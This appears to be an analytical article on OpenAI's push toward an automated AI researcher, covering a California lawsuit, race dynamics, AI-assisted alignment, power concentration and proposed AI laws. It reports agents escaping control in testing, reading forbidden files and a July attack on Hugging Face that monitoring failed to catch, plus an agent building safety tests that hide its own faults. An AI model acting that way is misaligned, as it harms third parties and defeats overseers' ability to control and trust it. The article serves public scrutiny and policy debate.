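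The complaint cites recursive self-improvement as one reason AI companies need stronger controls. It quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". It alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

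The number matters because OpenAI is asking the public to trust its own account of how it automates research. A loss of control could range from an agent reading one forbidden file to an attack on another company, so the 80 incidents may not all have been serious. But if the state's figures are right, people outside OpenAI knew of only about a third of them.

Accounts of the July attack also differ. In its first statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. According to the complaint, the company has said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff noticed something odd in their own network without realising where it led, but the monitoring would still have failed at its most important job, detecting a loss of control.

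Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The fact that other laboratories have the same problem is a weak defence against the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

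Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the penalty would be $400,000, about what OpenAI spent every six minutes on average in 2025. The total would be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for every customer misled by a statement. A court order would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalty, since Bonta also wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. An order that set conditions for testing agents could directly affect work on the automated researcher.

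### Staying at the frontier

OpenAI's leaders know about these dangers and still want to build the system. Pachocki thinks OpenAI can't stay at the frontier without it. Writing about the company's earlier bet on scale, he said it had hoped to influence the effects of AGI from the frontier. A laboratory that fell behind would have less say over industry standards and fewer powerful models on which to test safety methods.

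But every leading laboratory can make this argument. Suppose OpenAI and one rival each choose whether to race or slow down. The table shows the value of each outcome to OpenAI, with 4 the best. The rival values its own outcomes the same way.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows down | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI races | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better for OpenAI whatever the rival does, because OpenAI gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Since this reasoning leaves both worse off, it is a reason for them to agree to slow down, and a poor reason to feel comfortable about racing.

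A binding rule that penalised racing by 2 points could change the result. OpenAI would then get 2 instead of 4 by racing against a slow rival, and 0 instead of 2 against a fast one, so slowing down would be better in both cases. The rule would work only if someone could detect racing, which is difficult when much of it happens inside private data centres.

The example also assumes that winning is worthwhile. If racing made a catastrophe likely enough, a laboratory would do better to slow down even if no other did, because the catastrophe would harm it too. Pachocki seems to accept this, writing that racing at all costs looks absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. He also writes that greatly accelerating AI research is not necessarily what researchers should collectively do. He presents the frontier argument as a description of where competition leads, which makes it more honest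 but less useful as a justification.

### Using AI for alignment research

OpenAI's second argument is that people may need AI's help to make AI safe. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it has learned to new situations, and Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. Until they have one, they have to test each training method by experiment. Agents can already do much of the routine work in these experiments, so the argument rests partly on abilities AI already has.

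The obvious objection is that OpenAI would be trusting systems whose alignment it has not established. An agent might design a safety test that misses the agent's own faults, even without intending to. For example, a model with a mistaken concept of honesty would probably build the same mistake into a test for honesty.

People can reduce the risk by checking the agent's work. If an agent finds an input that makes a model lie, a researcher can confirm this by trying the input. A claim that a model will never lie is much harder to check, because no list of examples can establish it. AI help is therefore easier to trust for finding faults than for making the final judgement that a system is safe. OpenAI could also give the work to older models that it understands better, though they would be less able researchers.

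A second difficulty is that automation also speeds up other AI research, so dangerous abilities may arrive before the safeguards for them are ready. Suppose a dangerous ability is 12 months away and the safety work it requires would also take 12 months. If agents make capability research three times as fast and safety research twice as fast, the ability arrives after four months and the safeguards after six, two months too late.

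This pattern is plausible because training improves easily measured abilities fastest, and it is easier to measure whether a model scores better than whether it has good values. Kahn reports that many AI safety experts have a similar fear about recursive self-improvement, that alignment may not keep up with other abilities. OpenAI could compensate by putting more people, chips and agents on safety. It increased its researchers' effort on safety and alignment during 2026. It has also committed to slowing or stopping development of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, though OpenAI itself would decide when that point had come.

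### Defence and the concentration of power

Pachocki considers defence the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Criminals and hostile governments will have capable agents, and some agents may pursue goals of their own. He thinks defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection. He says there is now only a short time to use the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems.

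Kahn calls this circular, because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. It isn't circular for one company if others will build such systems anyway. A hospital, for example, needs better defences against AI attackers whether or not OpenAI helped create those attackers. But the objection is a good one when applied to the leading laboratories together, because each new generation of their models adds to the threat that the next is supposed to counter.

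The July incident provides some evidence for both sides. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and worked out what had happened largely with its own AI, and OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face used open-source models. So a defender without the most powerful models could contain an attack by stronger ones. But Hugging Face contained it only after the attackers had obtained what they wanted, and better defensive AI might have stopped them sooner.

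Defence also doesn't obviously require an automated AI researcher. OpenAI can give hospitals and software companies access to its existing models, as it did for Hugging Face after the attack, without using those models to build their successors faster. The defence argument is stronger if rivals keep advancing, because defenders then need newer models too, but it then depends on the same race as the frontier argument.

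Powerful defensive systems would also give their owner power. Pachocki himself warns of an extreme concentration of power once "a few people operating a large computer" can do what used to take thousands of experts. Better alignment leaves this danger in place and could increase it if an aligned system simply does what its owner wants.

Large projects have so far needed many skilled people, who could object, leave or tell others what was going on. An automated researcher would weaken that check at the company that built it. OpenAI's answer is democratic control, supported by public information about its progress, and its aim of giving everyone a personal AGI. But one personal agent would not offset OpenAI's advantage if the company had a million.

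### Calls to slow down and to leave

For now OpenAI depends on its staff, and some have used the power this gives them. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The July pause supports the second claim. But Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's, because his job had been to explain OpenAI's precautions to the public.

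On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging staff who care about safety to quit the leading laboratories. A company that lost enough of them would find it harder to do its research and to persuade others that it was responsible. Those who left could also speak more freely.

If worried staff resigned, safety decisions would fall to the colleagues who stayed, who might be less worried. It probably mattered who decided in July which experiments could resume. Staff can reasonably disagree about resigning, depending on whether their managers listen to them. But those who hope to use a threat to resign have a reason not to wait too long, since the threat will be less effective as agents take over more of their work.

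Pachocki has stayed at OpenAI and called for a slower pace. In September he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Kahn finds this somewhat contradictory because Pachocki also argues for training smarter models quickly.

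The two positions are compatible if OpenAI moves quickly only while it can establish that its systems are safe enough. But Pachocki's essay doesn't specify what evidence would make OpenAI slow down, or by how much. "For much longer" could mean three months or two years. Without a more exact standard, a company could claim to be following his advice whether it kept racing or stopped tomorrow.

The laboratories wrote their current safety frameworks themselves and can revise them. Pachocki wants such commitments to become widely mandated conditions for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also thinks coordination between governments needs to become a top priority. Mandatory standards could change the choices in the table above if they covered all the main competitors.

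### Disclosure, control and a ban

OpenAI has asked for more modest legislation too. In September it proposed that governments require AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It had already asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's AI safety law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described that request as a break with the assumption that companies always want fewer regulations.

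Mandatory disclosure would let outsiders compare laboratories and see whether research was accelerating before the results reached the market. It would help most if the law specified how to measure progress, because otherwise one company could count tasks that its agents finished alone while another counted those they finished with help. An independent party would also have to check the figures.

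Companies would resist publishing some of the most useful information, as Anthropic did when it redacted evidence from METR's assessment. OpenAI also intends to balance openness against protecting security and proprietary information. Confidential reports to a regulator could solve part of this problem, though the public would then have to trust the regulator's summary.

Disclosure alone doesn't slow anyone down, and could encourage a race if each laboratory saw how close its rivals were. Two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the July attack, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress that would go further, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, and cites the incident as an example of why. Such a switch is useful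 only if the developer realizes in time that it should use it.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* Neither ban had become law by early December.

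Such a ban would apply directly to the automated researcher, but legislators would have to decide what counts as self-improvement. If it includes any AI system that helps to build its successor, the laboratories are already doing it, since agents write much of their code and monitor their training runs. A law that broad would forbid using a model to fix a bug in a training script. If the law applied only to fully automated research, a company could avoid it by having a person approve each project, even if that person approved everything. A limit on how much of the work agents may do without review would be more precise, but inspectors would need access to the records that OpenAI now analyses for itself.
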